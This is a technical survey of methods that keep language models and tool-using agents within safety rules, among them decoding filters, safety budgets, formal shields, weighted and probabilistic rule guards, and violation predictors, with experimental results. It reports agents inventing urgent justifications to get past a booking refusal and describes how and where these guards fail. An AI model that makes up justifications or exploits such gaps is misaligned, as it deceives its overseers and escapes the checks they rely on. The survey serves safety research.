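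Einbinder and colleagues also tested robustness by adding random noise to the scores at every token. They used three sets of prompts and five noise levels, from none to twice the normal variation of the score within a reply. Filtering produced a higher share of harmless replies than tilting in 14 of the 15 settings. The exception was BeaverTails at the second-highest noise level, where 90% of replies were harmless with tilting and 89% with filtering.

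| Harmless replies | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84% | 76% | 86% |
| Filtering, no noise | 93.5% | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Filtering, most noise | 94.5% | 87.5% | 89.5% |
| Tilting, no noise | 90.5% | 79.5% | 88.5% |
| Tilting, most noise | 89% | 79.5% | 87% |

This is weaker evidence of robustness than the count suggests, because filtering was already ahead without noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the heaviest noise lowered filtering's result by 6 points and left tilting's unchanged. Tilting also ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest setting tested, so there was little gain for noise to reduce.

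The researchers chose these settings so that both methods aimed at roughly the same level c, but this favors filtering because it requires every token to reach c, while tilting requires only the average to do so. The noise was also new at each token, so its effects could partly cancel out over a reply, whereas a trained scorer may misjudge the same phrase every time. The experiment does show that filtering can improve on the base model even with very noisy scores.

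### Keeping a budget of harm

Filtering judges the future from each point on and doesn't keep account of harm that has already accumulated. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, developed a method for reinforcement learning that does. The agent starts with a safety budget d. Each step has a cost of zero or more, which the program subtracts from the budget. The amount left becomes part of the state that the agent sees, a technique called safety-state augmentation. Without the discounting of later costs, the rule is

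zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cost of step t, starting from z₀ = d

The email assistant's cap rule has the same form, with $500 per recipient per day as the budget and each transfer's amount as its cost.

Training minimizes a cost for doing the task badly, and this cost becomes infinite once the agent exceeds its safety budget. Even a tiny chance of exceeding the budget would make the expected cost of a policy (a way of choosing actions) infinite, so a policy with a finite expected cost must stay within the budget with probability one, or "almost surely". The safety costs must not be negative, because later steps could then bring the total back within the budget after the agent had exceeded it.

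This is stricter than a limit on the average cost, which an agent can meet by being very careful from some starting positions and reckless from others. Sootla and colleagues saw this happen with a simulated double pendulum. In the same experiment, an agent that wasn't shown its remaining budget became overcautious, left part of the budget unused and did worse at its task.

A program can't train with infinite costs, so it uses a large number instead. Sootla and colleagues stress that this solves the problem only approximately. In a simpler pendulum task, every test run stayed within the budget, while methods that limited the average cost had some runs that exceeded it. In a harder task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe areas, and a few runs exceeded the budget. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced violations in the double-pendulum task, but penalties of 10,000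 or more led to additional violations, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, apply the idea to language models in a system called InferenceGuard. Each token counts as an action, and a learned cost model scores the text for harm as it is generated, with a budget of 10 per reply. They prove that if an optimal policy with a finite expected cost exists, it is almost surely safe. Such a policy must give zero probability to every reply that exceeds the budget. Tilting can't produce one if the base model has any chance of exceeding the budget, because every reply the base model could give keeps a nonzero probability.

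The theorem doesn't show that such a policy exists for a given prompt, or that a program will find it. InferenceGuard searches for good replies without computing the optimal policy:

1. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. It heavily penalizes those that have overspent, or that a trained critic expects to overspend. The critic reads the model's hidden states and also predicts how helpful the finished reply will be.
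3. It keeps the best quarter and continues from there.

If every continuation fails, the program samples once more, avoiding at each position the tokens it just tried there. If the new continuations also fail, it proceeds with the best continuation it has, much like the fallback in value-filtered decoding.

Ji and colleagues tested two models on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. For Alpaca, which had no safety training, the share of replies within the budget rose from 29.5% to 91.0%. For Beaver, a safety-trained model, it rose from 75.9% to 100%. Both models' replies also scored higher for helpfulness. The search increased the time per reply from 1.1 to 71 seconds for Alpaca and from 1.2 to 39 seconds for Beaver.

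Tracking the budget also helped in a simpler search, in which the program generated 200 complete replies from Beaver and picked the best. Its picks were within the budget 85.8% of the time when it only subtracted a penalty for harm, and 97.8% of the time when it enforced the budget.

Alpaca's rate of 91% per reply is well short of "almost surely". At that rate, the chance that 50 independent replies all stay within the budget is below 1%. Beaver's 100% is much better, but results on a finite set of test prompts don't prove that the search always succeeds. Ji and colleagues also leave open whether their guarantee extends to jailbreaks. Tan, Dong and colleagues address jailbreaks in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation* with a method that adds up risk over the whole output, and they object that earlier defenses reject too much harmless text.

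InferenceGuard's replies would be safe only by the standard of its cost model, even if its search were perfect. The experiments used the same cost model to guide the search and measure the result, so the 100% means that the program always found a reply that scored as safe. A search through many candidates can also favor replies that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. When Ji and colleagues had ARGS choose Beaver's tokens with the cost model, 98.4% of replies stayed within the budget, but their helpfulness scores fell sharply and the published examples are barely coherent. The cost model also gives negative scores, averaging −2.89 for Beaver's ordinary replies, so the theorem applies only if the program counts these as zero when it updates the budget.

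A shield's guarantee also depends on its predicates, but the cap rule needs only a record of transfers. If costs came from that record, a budget that the agent could never overspend would actually limit the money it sends, but nobody has such a record for the harm in a piece of text.

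## Combining the two inside the token distribution

Shields and learned guidance meet in a single formula. Let V be the value function, with "safe" now meaning that the output obeys some rule. By Bayes' rule, if we know that the finished output will obey the rule, the probability that the next token is z becomes

p(z | output obeys the rule) = p(z) · V(z) / V

where V(z) is the value after adding z and V is the value before. This is exact conditioning. It is a form of guidance, because it multiplies each token's probability by a score. It also works as a shield, because any token that makes compliance impossible has a value of zero and never appears. FUDGE, described earlier, approximates this formula with a classifier.

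Masking is much cruder because it removes only the tokens whose value is zero and keeps the rest in their original proportions, however small their values. Suppose the email assistant has sent Ana $300 today and the user asks it to send her $250 more, but the cap allows only another $200. The next token begins either a transfer (A) or a question to the user (B). After A, the base model would choose an amount within the cap only 1% of the time, while after B it always complies with the cap.

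| Next token | Base model | Value | Masking | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (transfer) | 90% | 0.01 | 90% | 8% |
| B (question) | 10% | 1 | 10% | 92% |

The last column is each of the products 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 divided by their sum. Masking lets A through because a legal transfer exists, and then removes every amount above $200. So 90% of the time the assistant sends Ana a sum that nobody asked for. A shield that checked the finished call would have stopped the $250 transfer before any money moved.

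Exact conditioning also gives both camps what they want. For any distribution q over whole outputs that always obeys the rule,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p conditioned on the rule) − ln P(rule obeyed)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the conditioned distribution is the closest to the base model among those that never break the rule. In the example, its divergence is 2.2, while masking's is at least 4.1. But conditioning only makes the base model's own ways of complying more likely. If the base model sometimes sends the money through Ben, which the cap rule allows, conditioning makes that more likely too.

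### The cost of exact conditioning

Researchers have studied this distortion mostly in constrained decoding, which uses masking to make a model write valid code or data. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a grammar that accepts strings of five binary digits, but requires any string that starts with 0 to be all zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings. If the model assigns every string the same probability, each valid one should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, the first digit is still 0 half the time, so 00000 appears with probability 1/2. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), the distortion arises because masking keeps the beginning of an output even when the most probable ways to continue it are errors.

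One remedy is to calculate V exactly, but that requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical. A program can instead let the base model write whole outputs and keep the first valid one. This samples from exactly the right distribution, but it takes 1/P(rule obeyed) attempts on average. That is about nine attempts in the transfer example, and a million for a rule the model obeys one time in a million.

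Other methods approximate the conditioned distribution. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) credits Park et al. with grammar-aligned decoding, which converges to that distribution only in the limit. *GrammarRL* moves the work into training, where the model generates outputs with the mask in place and learns from rewards for the finished outputs.

Sequential Monte Carlo spends extra computation at runtime by writing many drafts in parallel. In the version in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025), every draft has a weight w. At each step, the program draws the draft's next token z from an easy distribution Q, such as the masked one, and updates the weight:

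w ← w · p(z) / Q(z) · ψ(draft with z) / ψ(draft)

Here ψ is any score for unfinished text. From time to time the program copies drafts with high weights and drops those with low ones. At the end, it can pick one draft with probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose the program writes 1,000 drafts in the transfer example, with masking as Q and ψ fixed at 1. About 900 begin with a transfer. In these drafts, removing the forbidden amounts raises the probability of the allowed ones a hundredfold, so each draft gets a weight of 0.01, for a total of 9. The other 100 drafts keep a weight of 1. Transfers therefore have 9/109 of the total weight, or 8%, as exact conditioning requires. With only ten drafts, there is a 35% chance that all of them begin with a transfer, in which case transfers have 100% of the weight even after reweighting.

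The scores ψ cancel out over a whole draft, except for a final factor that enforces the rule. A learned value function could therefore serve as ψ without weakening the guarantee. The more accurate the function is, the fewer drafts the program needs. An inaccurate function wastes computation, but the program still rejects every output that breaks the rule.

For an agent, the method works only up to the next consequential tool call. A program can draft a hundred versions of a transfer and discard 99, but it can't execute a hundred transfers to compare what happens next. The value of a call also depends on tool results that the language model doesn't generate. The systems built for agents therefore don't attempt exact conditioning over a whole task.

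### Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, which checks a tool call against formal rules while the model is still generating its response. Its rule language has five basic statements:

- **Before:** every call to one tool requires an earlier call to another.
- **After:** every call to one tool requires a later call to another.
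- **Seq:** two calls both happen, in a given order.
- **Forall:** every call to a tool meets a condition.
- **Exists:** some call to a tool meets a condition.

Conditions can refer to arguments, to the results of earlier calls and to facts in the tools' own records. One rule for a shop says that before reading an order, the agent must have looked up the customer by email, the lookup must have succeeded, and the order must belong to that customer. Agent-C translates this into first-order logic, which can talk about "every" and "some" step. In simplified form, the result is

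for every step t that reads an order, there is an earlier step t′ that looked up a customer, and the customer found at t′ owns the order

The owner's name comes from the shop's database, through a read-only function that the tool's developers supply.

Agent-C checks each proposed call with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a set of logical formulas true. Given the trace, the proposed call and the rules, the solver looks for a continuation that satisfies every rule. An After rule can therefore stay unfulfilled as long as a later call could still fulfill it. When the agent tries to stop, Agent-C adds an end marker and checks again. If a required call is still missing, the run ends with an error, but Agent-C doesn't force the agent to make the call.

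Agent-C checks only that some acceptable continuation exists, which is a weaker test than the game in classical shields, where every possible response of the environment is considered. In the earlier conflict between confirming every transfer and sending nothing after a revocation, Agent-C would allow a transfer because the user may never revoke access, whereas a classical shield would forbid it because a revocation is possible.

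With an open-weight model, whose token probabilities are available, Agent-C works as follows:

1. The model writes the tool's name.
2. It writes the arguments one by one. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where a number belongs, the program deletes that argument and the model writes it again.
3. Once the call is complete, the program fetches the necessary facts and runs the solver.
4. If the solver finds a valid continuation, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the program backtracks by deleting everything from the tool's name onward, and the model tries again, with a penalty that discourages the same violation.
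5. After a set number of failures, the program adds an error message to the prompt instead.

The rule check therefore runs on a complete call before it is added to the conversation. This resembles keeping the first valid output, but applied to each call separately. With ordinary random sampling and no penalty or retry limit, it would give the permitted calls their correct relative probabilities. However, Kamath and colleagues ran the open-weight models at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most likely token and would repeat itself without a penalty.

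For closed models, Agent-C discards the whole response and prompts the model again, which wastes more tokens than backtracking. With Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, the model generated an average of 257 rejected tokens per response with reprompting and 18 with backtracking. Backtracking also raised task success from 36.5% to 42.1%.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace so far complies with the rules and Agent-C returns a tool call, the trace still complies after adding that call. Every run that ends without an error therefore complies. The proof assumes that nothing else changes the tools' records during the run. If the solver exceeds its time limit, two minutes in the tests, Agent-C discards the call, so a timeout can block a compliant call but can't let a violating one through.

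They tested the system on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule.

| Model | Retail: unguarded | Retail: AgentSpec | Retail: Agent-C | Airline: unguarded | Airline: AgentSpec | Airline: Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 29.4% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 26.7% | 39.3% |
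| Qwen3-14B | 17.5% | 32.0% | 52.8% | 14.7% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 37.4% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | not tested | 80.5% | 42.0% | not tested | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | not tested | 73.6% | 38.0% | not tested | 42.8% |

With Agent-C, every run obeyed the rules, as the theorem predicts. Without it, Qwen3-32B obeyed them in 38% of retail runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 93%. The small models had the most to gain in task success, partly because a finished task counts as a failure if the agent broke a rule along the way. The closed models made modest gains. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that success across both sets of tasks rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5.

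The checks and retries slowed the agent. An ordinary task with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no guard. Qwen3-8B completed the same share of tasks whether people wrote the formal rules by hand or Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them from the shop's prose policy.

### STARs

Agent-C doesn't make a required call more likely. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in reinforcement learning with a shield that also pushes an agent toward its unmet obligations. The shield works with any policy that gives each available action a probability, without retraining it.

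The method first solves a game between the agent and its environment, as classical shields do. The solution marks three kinds of action in each state. The first kind is unsafe, and the agent must never take it. The second is harmless if taken occasionally, but the agent must eventually stop taking it. The third consists of groups of actions that lead toward meeting a requirement. If the agent keeps getting the chance to take an action from one of these groups, it must keep doing so.

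At each step, the shield changes the probability μ(a) of each action a to

- 0, if a is unsafe;
- μ(a) − γ · m, if the agent must eventually stop taking a, where m is how often it has done so;
- μ(a) + γ · n, if a leads toward a requirement, where n is the number of chances the agent has passed up since it last took such an action;
- μ(a), in all other cases.

The shield then rescales the results, removes any action whose probability is at most a threshold θ, and rescales again. The operator sets the strength γ and can change it while the agent runs, for example when a robot's battery is low.

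Suppose a robot has a 1% probability of heading for its charging station at each step and otherwise keeps working. With γ = 0.1, the probability of heading for the charger rises to 51% after ten missed chances and 91% after a hundred. If the threshold θ is 0.05, it reaches 100% after 188 missed chances, because the probability of continuing to work has then fallen below θ. With γ = 1 and the same threshold, it reaches 100% after 19.

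Anand and colleagues prove that, for every γ above zero, the shielded agent meets its whole specification, including the liveness requirements, from any state in which the game is winnable. They also prove that the operator can make the shield's interference as small as they like. For any history length and any tolerance ε, some setting of γ and θ ensures that the shield lowers the probability of each history that could still satisfy the specification by at most ε. Under further conditions on the environment, the agent's expected reward also stays within ε of the original.

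This is consistent with Ray's theorem that a gate can enforce only safety properties, because Ray's gate must leave every permitted sequence of calls unchanged, while STARs may alter permitted behavior slightly. The two guarantees also trade off against each other. A small γ keeps the agent close to its original behavior but delays the required action, so an agent with a step limit may run out of steps before taking it.

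Anand and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated robot that collected rewards on 383 small grids. The shield made the robot return to a target region. They compared this with adding randomness to the robot's choices, which also brings it to the target eventually. At similar rewards, the shielded robot visited the target much more often, because the shield led it there instead of letting it wander. Returning reduced the robot's rewards more when the target was far from where it collected them. In another test, the shield made a simulated lunar lander land on the pad, although the lander had learned to touch down safely anywhere.

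Grid and lander environments have a small, known set of states and actions. To apply the same idea to a language model, a developer needs to model office work as a finite game and find a way to turn a preference for an action into changes in the probabilities of individual tokens.

### From a manual to a game

MENTOR, by some of the same researchers, provides both. It starts from a manual in ordinary language. In the running example, a company requires employees to check the distance before booking any travel, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only when the reason is urgent and no economy seat is available. A user asks the agent to book a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago.

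Language models translate the manual once, in advance. One writes the formal rules, and another writes sample traces and labels them as compliant or not. An ordinary program compares the labels with the rules' verdicts, and the models revise whatever disagrees. The result has two parts. Temporal formulas govern the order of calls:

¬(book train ∨ book flight) W check distance

G(distance under 500 km → G ¬book flight)

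F(successful booking)

MENTOR tracks each formula separately for each route. Argument constraints govern what a call may contain:

class = business → urgent reason and no economy seat

An SMT solver checks these, and can also search for allowed values.

MENTOR then turns the temporal formulas into a game in which the agent picks a tool and the environment picks the result. The game's states record only what the rules still require, such as "distance unchecked, booking due", so the game stays finite without a model of airlines and customers. As in STARs, the solution marks tools as unsafe or as progressing toward a requirement not yet met. At the start, the two booking tools are unsafe, as is `done`, the call that ends the task. The distance check is progressing. `done` becomes safe only after a successful booking.

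The game needs structured facts, but users and many tools supply prose, so a labeling model translates it. The model turns the user's request into an artificial call that records the route, the class and the absence of an urgent reason. It gives each free-text result one label from a short list, such as "at least 500 km", or no label. The decisions after that are deterministic. Both translations can be wrong, and MENTOR's guarantee applies only to the facts as translated.

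If the agent tries to book the train immediately, the prompt shield blocks the call, cites the rule and suggests the distance check. When the check returns 700 km, the agent tries to book a business-class flight, and MENTOR suggests the same flight in economy. If a call is allowed but makes no progress, the shield runs it and adds a reminder of the unmet duties.

The suggestion matters because agents can respond to other refusals by making up a justification. In a similar task, the booking tool rejected business class with a message that it required an urgent need, and unshielded agents often invented one. MENTOR accepts an urgent reason only if the user stated it in the request.

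### Masking and boosting tokens

The token shield does everything the prompt shield does and also changes the token probabilities while the model writes a tool call. Before rescaling, the new probability of a token z is

- 0, if z is masked;
- p(z) + η · b, if z is boosted;
- p(z), in all other cases.

The boost applies to tokens that continue a progressing call. Its strength is set by η, which was 0.5 in the experiments, and by a counter b, which starts at 1 and grows with every step at which the agent doesn't make that call. A token with a base probability of 1% rises to 34% when b is 1 and to 67% when b is 4. If the mask has also removed an unsafe call that held 90% of the probability, the token rises to 85% when b is 1.

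The boost is the same size whatever probability the base model gave the call, and no classifier estimates its effect on the outcome. MENTOR is therefore a graded shield rather than an approximation to exact conditioning. Its mask also has the weakness described at the start of this section, because it checks whether a permitted call exists without accounting for how likely the model is to write one.

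Different tool names can start with the same token. `book_flight` and `book_train` both begin with "book", so MENTOR masks "book" only if every tool whose name could follow from it is unsafe. For arguments, it masks only the token that would complete a value it has identified as unsafe, such as "business", because masking earlier tokens could also rule out safe values that begin the same way.

The program must still check the finished call in the same way as the prompt shield, and block it if necessary, because the mask treats each argument separately. The assistant's personal-data rule may allow Ben as a recipient and Ana's medical details as text, but forbid an email that sends those details to Ben. The mask also covers only candidate values taken from the conversation so far and from MENTOR's earlier suggestions, so the model can still write an unsafe value that appears in neither.

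In the main tests, agents could make 40 calls, and after 25 MENTOR let them end the task even with a duty unfulfilled.

### When text was enough

Anand and colleagues ran four open-weight models on their own benchmark, MANTRA, which covers company operations, the game *Sneaky Sasquatch*, and retail and airline service. They used three other guards as baselines: AgentSpec, Progent and DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge compliance. The AgentSpec rules came from MENTOR's own translation process. The next table gives the success rate of a single run, averaged equally over the four models and four domains.

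| Guard | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| DynaGuard | 36% |
| Progent | 46% |
| AgentSpec | 51% |
| MENTOR, token shield | 63% |
| MENTOR, prompt shield | 65% |

Progent checks each call only against its own arguments, so it can't express a rule like "scan the software before installing it". DynaGuard can read the history but judged inconsistently. When agents invented an urgent reason for business class, it blocked ten of the attempts and allowed two. AgentSpec did better than both MENTOR shields in some cases. With Qwen3.6, the largest of the four models, AgentSpec reached 84% on operations tasks, against 79% for the prompt shield.

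Anand and colleagues mainly report a stricter measure, the chance that five runs of the same task all succeed. An agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs would score 59% on it. The table compares the two shields, both using GPT-4.1 as the labeling model.

| Domain (prompt / token) | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 21% / 38% | 64% / 55% | 70% / 66% | 77% / 57% |
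| Sneaky Sasquatch | 9% / 42% | 77% / 37% | 65% / 58% | 79% / 65% |
| Retail | 18% / 30% | 26% / 40% | 39% / 18% | 25% / 25% |
| Airline | 36% / 57% | 57% / 61% | 64% / 55% | 66% / 50% |

Standard errors are 4 to 8 percentage points, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance. Still, Llama 3.1 did better with the token shield in all four domains, while the other three models did better with the prompt shield in nine of twelve cases.

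One of the *Sneaky Sasquatch* tasks shows why Llama 3.1 needed more than text instructions. The agent had to check the inventory, then give a suitable food to a patient with low magnesium. Llama 3.1 tried to give milk without checking. The prompt shield blocked this and spelled out the inventory call, but the model made other calls, tried the milk again and never treated the patient. The token shield stopped the model from writing the name of the food-giving tool and made the inventory call more likely. The model then checked the inventory, found cheese and gave it to the patient.

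The stronger models' losses are harder to explain. These models received the same text with the token shield as with the prompt shield, so the losses must come from the other changes. Masking and boosting are the most obvious possible causes. The token shield also ran without the usual cutoff on unlikely tokens, which could have removed boosted ones, and running without it could by itself have made the models less reliable. Agents also proposed more calls with the token shield. On airline tasks, Llama 3.1 proposed an average of 28, compared with 15 without a shield and 6 with the prompt shield.

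Even Llama 3.1 didn't always need the token shield. On AgentOrca, a benchmark by other researchers, it failed every task in at least one of five runs without a shield. With the prompt shield, it completed 76% of banking tasks and 85% of healthcare tasks in all five runs, compared with 43% and 59% with the token shield. The other three models also did better with the prompt shield in both domains.

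In other work too, more capable models tend to gain less from constraints during generation. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* reports that when the constraint matched the target language, it helped a model with 2 billion parameters more than one with 32 billion.

Some benchmarks miss the errors that argument constraints prevent. On SOP-Bench, agents look up a patient's details and then register the patient with the results. The scorer ignores call arguments, and the registration tool returns the right answer whatever the agent enters. Anand and colleagues found that 68% of the runs the scorer counted as successes for unguarded Qwen3 contained a registration that didn't match the lookups, compared with none with the prompt shield.

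The token shield needs a separate implementation for each tool-call format. Anand and colleagues could use only the prompt shield on closed models, which do not provide full token probabilities. The prompt shield raised the share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini on airline service, but only from 23% to 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on retail.

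## Combining the two around the tool call

Operators of closed models usually can't change token probabilities, but they can add a learned component to a check on the finished tool call. This component can estimate the facts that a rule refers to, predict where the agent's actions will lead, or decide whether to allow calls that the rules leave undecided. How much of the shield's guarantee remains depends on whether a mistake by the learned component can override a rule.

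### Rules with learned weights

An ordinary shield treats every rule as absolute, so one badly translated rule can block many legitimate calls. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) instead gives each rule a weight learned from examples of safe and unsafe actions.

GPT-4o first extracts rules from policy documents, such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook, and writes them in temporal logic. It then revises vague rules and merges duplicates, and people can correct the result. When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that kind of action. It determines whether each predicate in them is true by searching the agent's history, calling a content-moderation service or running a small trained model.

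The verdict comes from a Markov logic network, in which every satisfied rule makes a situation more probable. Let S₁ be the total weight of the rules that hold if the agent acts, and S₀ the total if it does not. With all other facts fixed,

P(act) = e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₀)

ShieldAgent allows the action if P(act) − P(not act) is at least a threshold ε.

Suppose a transfer would break the email assistant's cap rule and no other rule applies. Not acting breaks no rule, so S₀ exceeds S₁ by the weight of the cap rule. If that weight is 2, the two probabilities are 12% and 88%, and the difference is −0.76. If the weight is 0.2, they are 45% and 55%, and the difference is −0.10. With ε = −0.2, ShieldAgent would block the transfer in the first case and allow it in the second. If another rule with weight 2.5 required the assistant to pay the rent today, ShieldAgent would allow the transfer even with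 a cap weight of 2.

So no rule with a finite weight is certain to hold, even though the logic and the threshold are fixed and even when every predicate is correct. A designer could make a rule absolute again by giving it an infinite weight. Chen and colleagues avoid this because some of the extracted rules may be wrong, and enforcing all of them strictly could cause many false blocks.

In a test on about 3,000 histories of web agents, including agents under attack, ShieldAgent classified 90.4% correctly when the attack came through the agent's memory and 91.7% when it came through a web page. On average it flagged 4.8% of the safe histories. A simpler guard asked GPT-4o about each rule in turn and flagged a history if any rule seemed violated. It was about 82% accurate and flagged 18.1% and 15.0% of the safe histories for the two types of attack, respectively. This fits the case against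 absolute rules, but the two guards also checked facts in different ways, so weighting the rules may not explain the whole gap.

The results were weaker when ShieldAgent accompanied a working agent, checking each step and returning feedback. Among the tasks the agent completed, the share that complied with policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7% on the software platform GitLab and from 67.9% to 80.5% on a map site. On each of the six sites tested, between a fifth and a half of completed tasks still broke a policy.

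### Uncertain facts under fixed rules

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, keep the rules fixed and attach the uncertainty to the facts. A language model reads the user's prompt and the chatbot's reply, then answers "True" or "False" for each predicate. The program doesn't use the answer itself, only the probabilities of the two tokens:

p = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

It passes these numbers to ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. ProbLog then calculates how likely each rule's conclusion is.

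In one test, a user asked how to blow up a balloon. The model gave a probability of 0.867 that the chatbot had refused and 0.621 that the context was harmless. A rule classifies a reply as an unnecessary refusal if both are true. ProbLog treats the two facts as independent, so it multiplies them:

0.867 × 0.621 ≈ 0.54

This is above the threshold of 0.5, so PL-Guard instructed the chatbot to answer the question.

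The outcome in such cases can depend on the assumption that the two facts are independent. Without it, the probability that both hold could be anywhere from 0.488 to 0.621, a range that includes the threshold. Multiplication also lowers the result as a rule gains conditions. Suppose a rule forbids emails that identify a person and reveal something about that person's health, and the model gives each condition a probability of 0.7. The product is 0.49, so the email would pass, although each condition is more likely true than false.

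The chance that at least one rule is broken grows with the number of rules. For eight independent rules that each have a 10% chance of being broken, it is 57%. PL-Guard therefore acts on only the most probable violation. If no violation reaches the threshold, it checks for an unnecessary refusal.

ProbLog's calculation is exact for the probabilities it receives, but those are uncalibrated, so a score of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean the model is right 70% of the time. PL-Guard also leaves the final reply to the chatbot, which may not follow the instruction. PL-Guard therefore guarantees no upper limit on the rate of harmful replies.

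Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which sound dangerous. A separate language model graded the replies.

| Method | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts answered | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 2.0% | 22.0% | 12 |
| Policy in the prompt | 33.2% | 0.0% | 15 |
| Model as judge | 5.2% | 6.0% | 33 |
| PL-Guard | 14.4% | 0.5% | 30 |

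Compared with no guard, PL-Guard prevented 43 harmful replies and added 31 unnecessary refusals. It prevented 11 more harmful replies than the judge but caused 23 more refusals. A stricter judge might have had the same results, so they don't show that the logic separates safe from unsafe prompts better than a judge does. Making the rules more detailed by going from 4 predicates to 16 reduced both kinds of error, but going to 24 changed neither.

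The logic also makes mistakes easier to locate. In the one case where the grader counted the answer as harmful, a user wanted another person's official record. The model gave probabilities of only 0.060 that the request was harmful and 0.107 that the reply was, so ProbLog put the risk at 0.006. The rules worked correctly, but no predicate represented whether the user was authorized to see the record. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding one, though they consider the reply, which directed the user to a government office, arguably safe.

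These tests covered only chat replies. For an agent, the same program could read the day's transfers from a record and assign the fact "over $500" a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If the program also blocked calls instead of only giving advice, the cap rule would be as firm as in an ordinary shield. Only rules that need the model's estimate, such as the personal-data rule, would be uncertain.

### Predicting violations from past runs

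Shields for tool-using agents omitted the backward search for danger because nobody had a model of the agent's environment. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) learns a rough model from recordings of the agent's behavior. In the paper's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. When the robot goes to fetch a package, it hasn't broken the rule yet, but a shield that waited until the tenth minute would intervene too late.

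ProbGuard works in five steps:

1. An expert chooses predicates, such as "stove on", "in the kitchen" and "away for ten minutes", and marks the unsafe combinations.
2. A program reduces each moment of the recorded runs to these yes-or-no facts, which leaves a small number of states.
3. It counts how often each state follows each other state and turns the counts into probabilities. It normally adds 1 to the count of every transition the expert considers possible, so that a rare one doesn't get a probability of zero.
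4. While the agent runs, a model checker, a program that analyzes formal models, calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from its current one.
5. If that probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

The model is a Markov chain, which means that the next state depends only on the current one. The risk in a safe state s is the average of the risks in the states that can follow it:

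risk(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · risk(s′)

Unsafe states have a risk of 1. Suppose the robot, when cooking, turns off the stove and finishes 80% of the time and leaves the kitchen 20% of the time. Once away, it returns 70% of the time and stays away too long 30% of the time. Then

risk(away) = 0.3 + 0.7 · risk(cooking)

risk(cooking) = 0.2 · risk(away)

The solutions are about 35% and 7%. With θ = 0.9, ProbGuard would let the robot cook but intervene as soon as it left the kitchen.

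This risk, like the value function, is calculated on the assumption that the agent keeps behaving as it usually does. A probabilistic shield would assign a low risk to leaving the kitchen if the robot could easily turn back.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues use an existing theorem to determine how much data the estimate needs. The aim is that

P(|estimated probability − true probability| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

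where the outer probability is over the random sampling of the recorded runs. For a chain with m states, it is enough if the number of recorded visits to each state i satisfies

nᵢ ≥ (1.1B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2m/δ) · [¼ − (maxⱼ |½ − pᵢⱼ| − ⅔ε)²]

Here pᵢⱼ is the observed share of moves from i that lead to j, and B measures how strongly small errors in single transitions can affect the long-run result. With four states, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and transitions that split evenly between two successors, each state needs about 300 visits if B is 1 and a hundred times as many if B is 10.

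With the same ε and δ, the household tasks in their experiments would need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs. In their driving tests, B was at least ten million, which made this bound useless, so they dropped the added counts there and used a weaker bound. That bound covers only the one probability ProbGuard calculates, and it requires 185 to 1,016 runs. All the experiments used 30 runs per task or driving scenario, which is too few for either bound to apply to the results.

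Even with enough data, the bound covers only sampling error. If the chosen predicates leave out something that affects the future, such as whether the robot has a second errand, more recordings won't correct the estimate. The chain may also stop describing the agent once warnings change its behavior.

The household tests used a simulated robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini.

| Intervention | Runs with unsafe behavior | Tasks completed |
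|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

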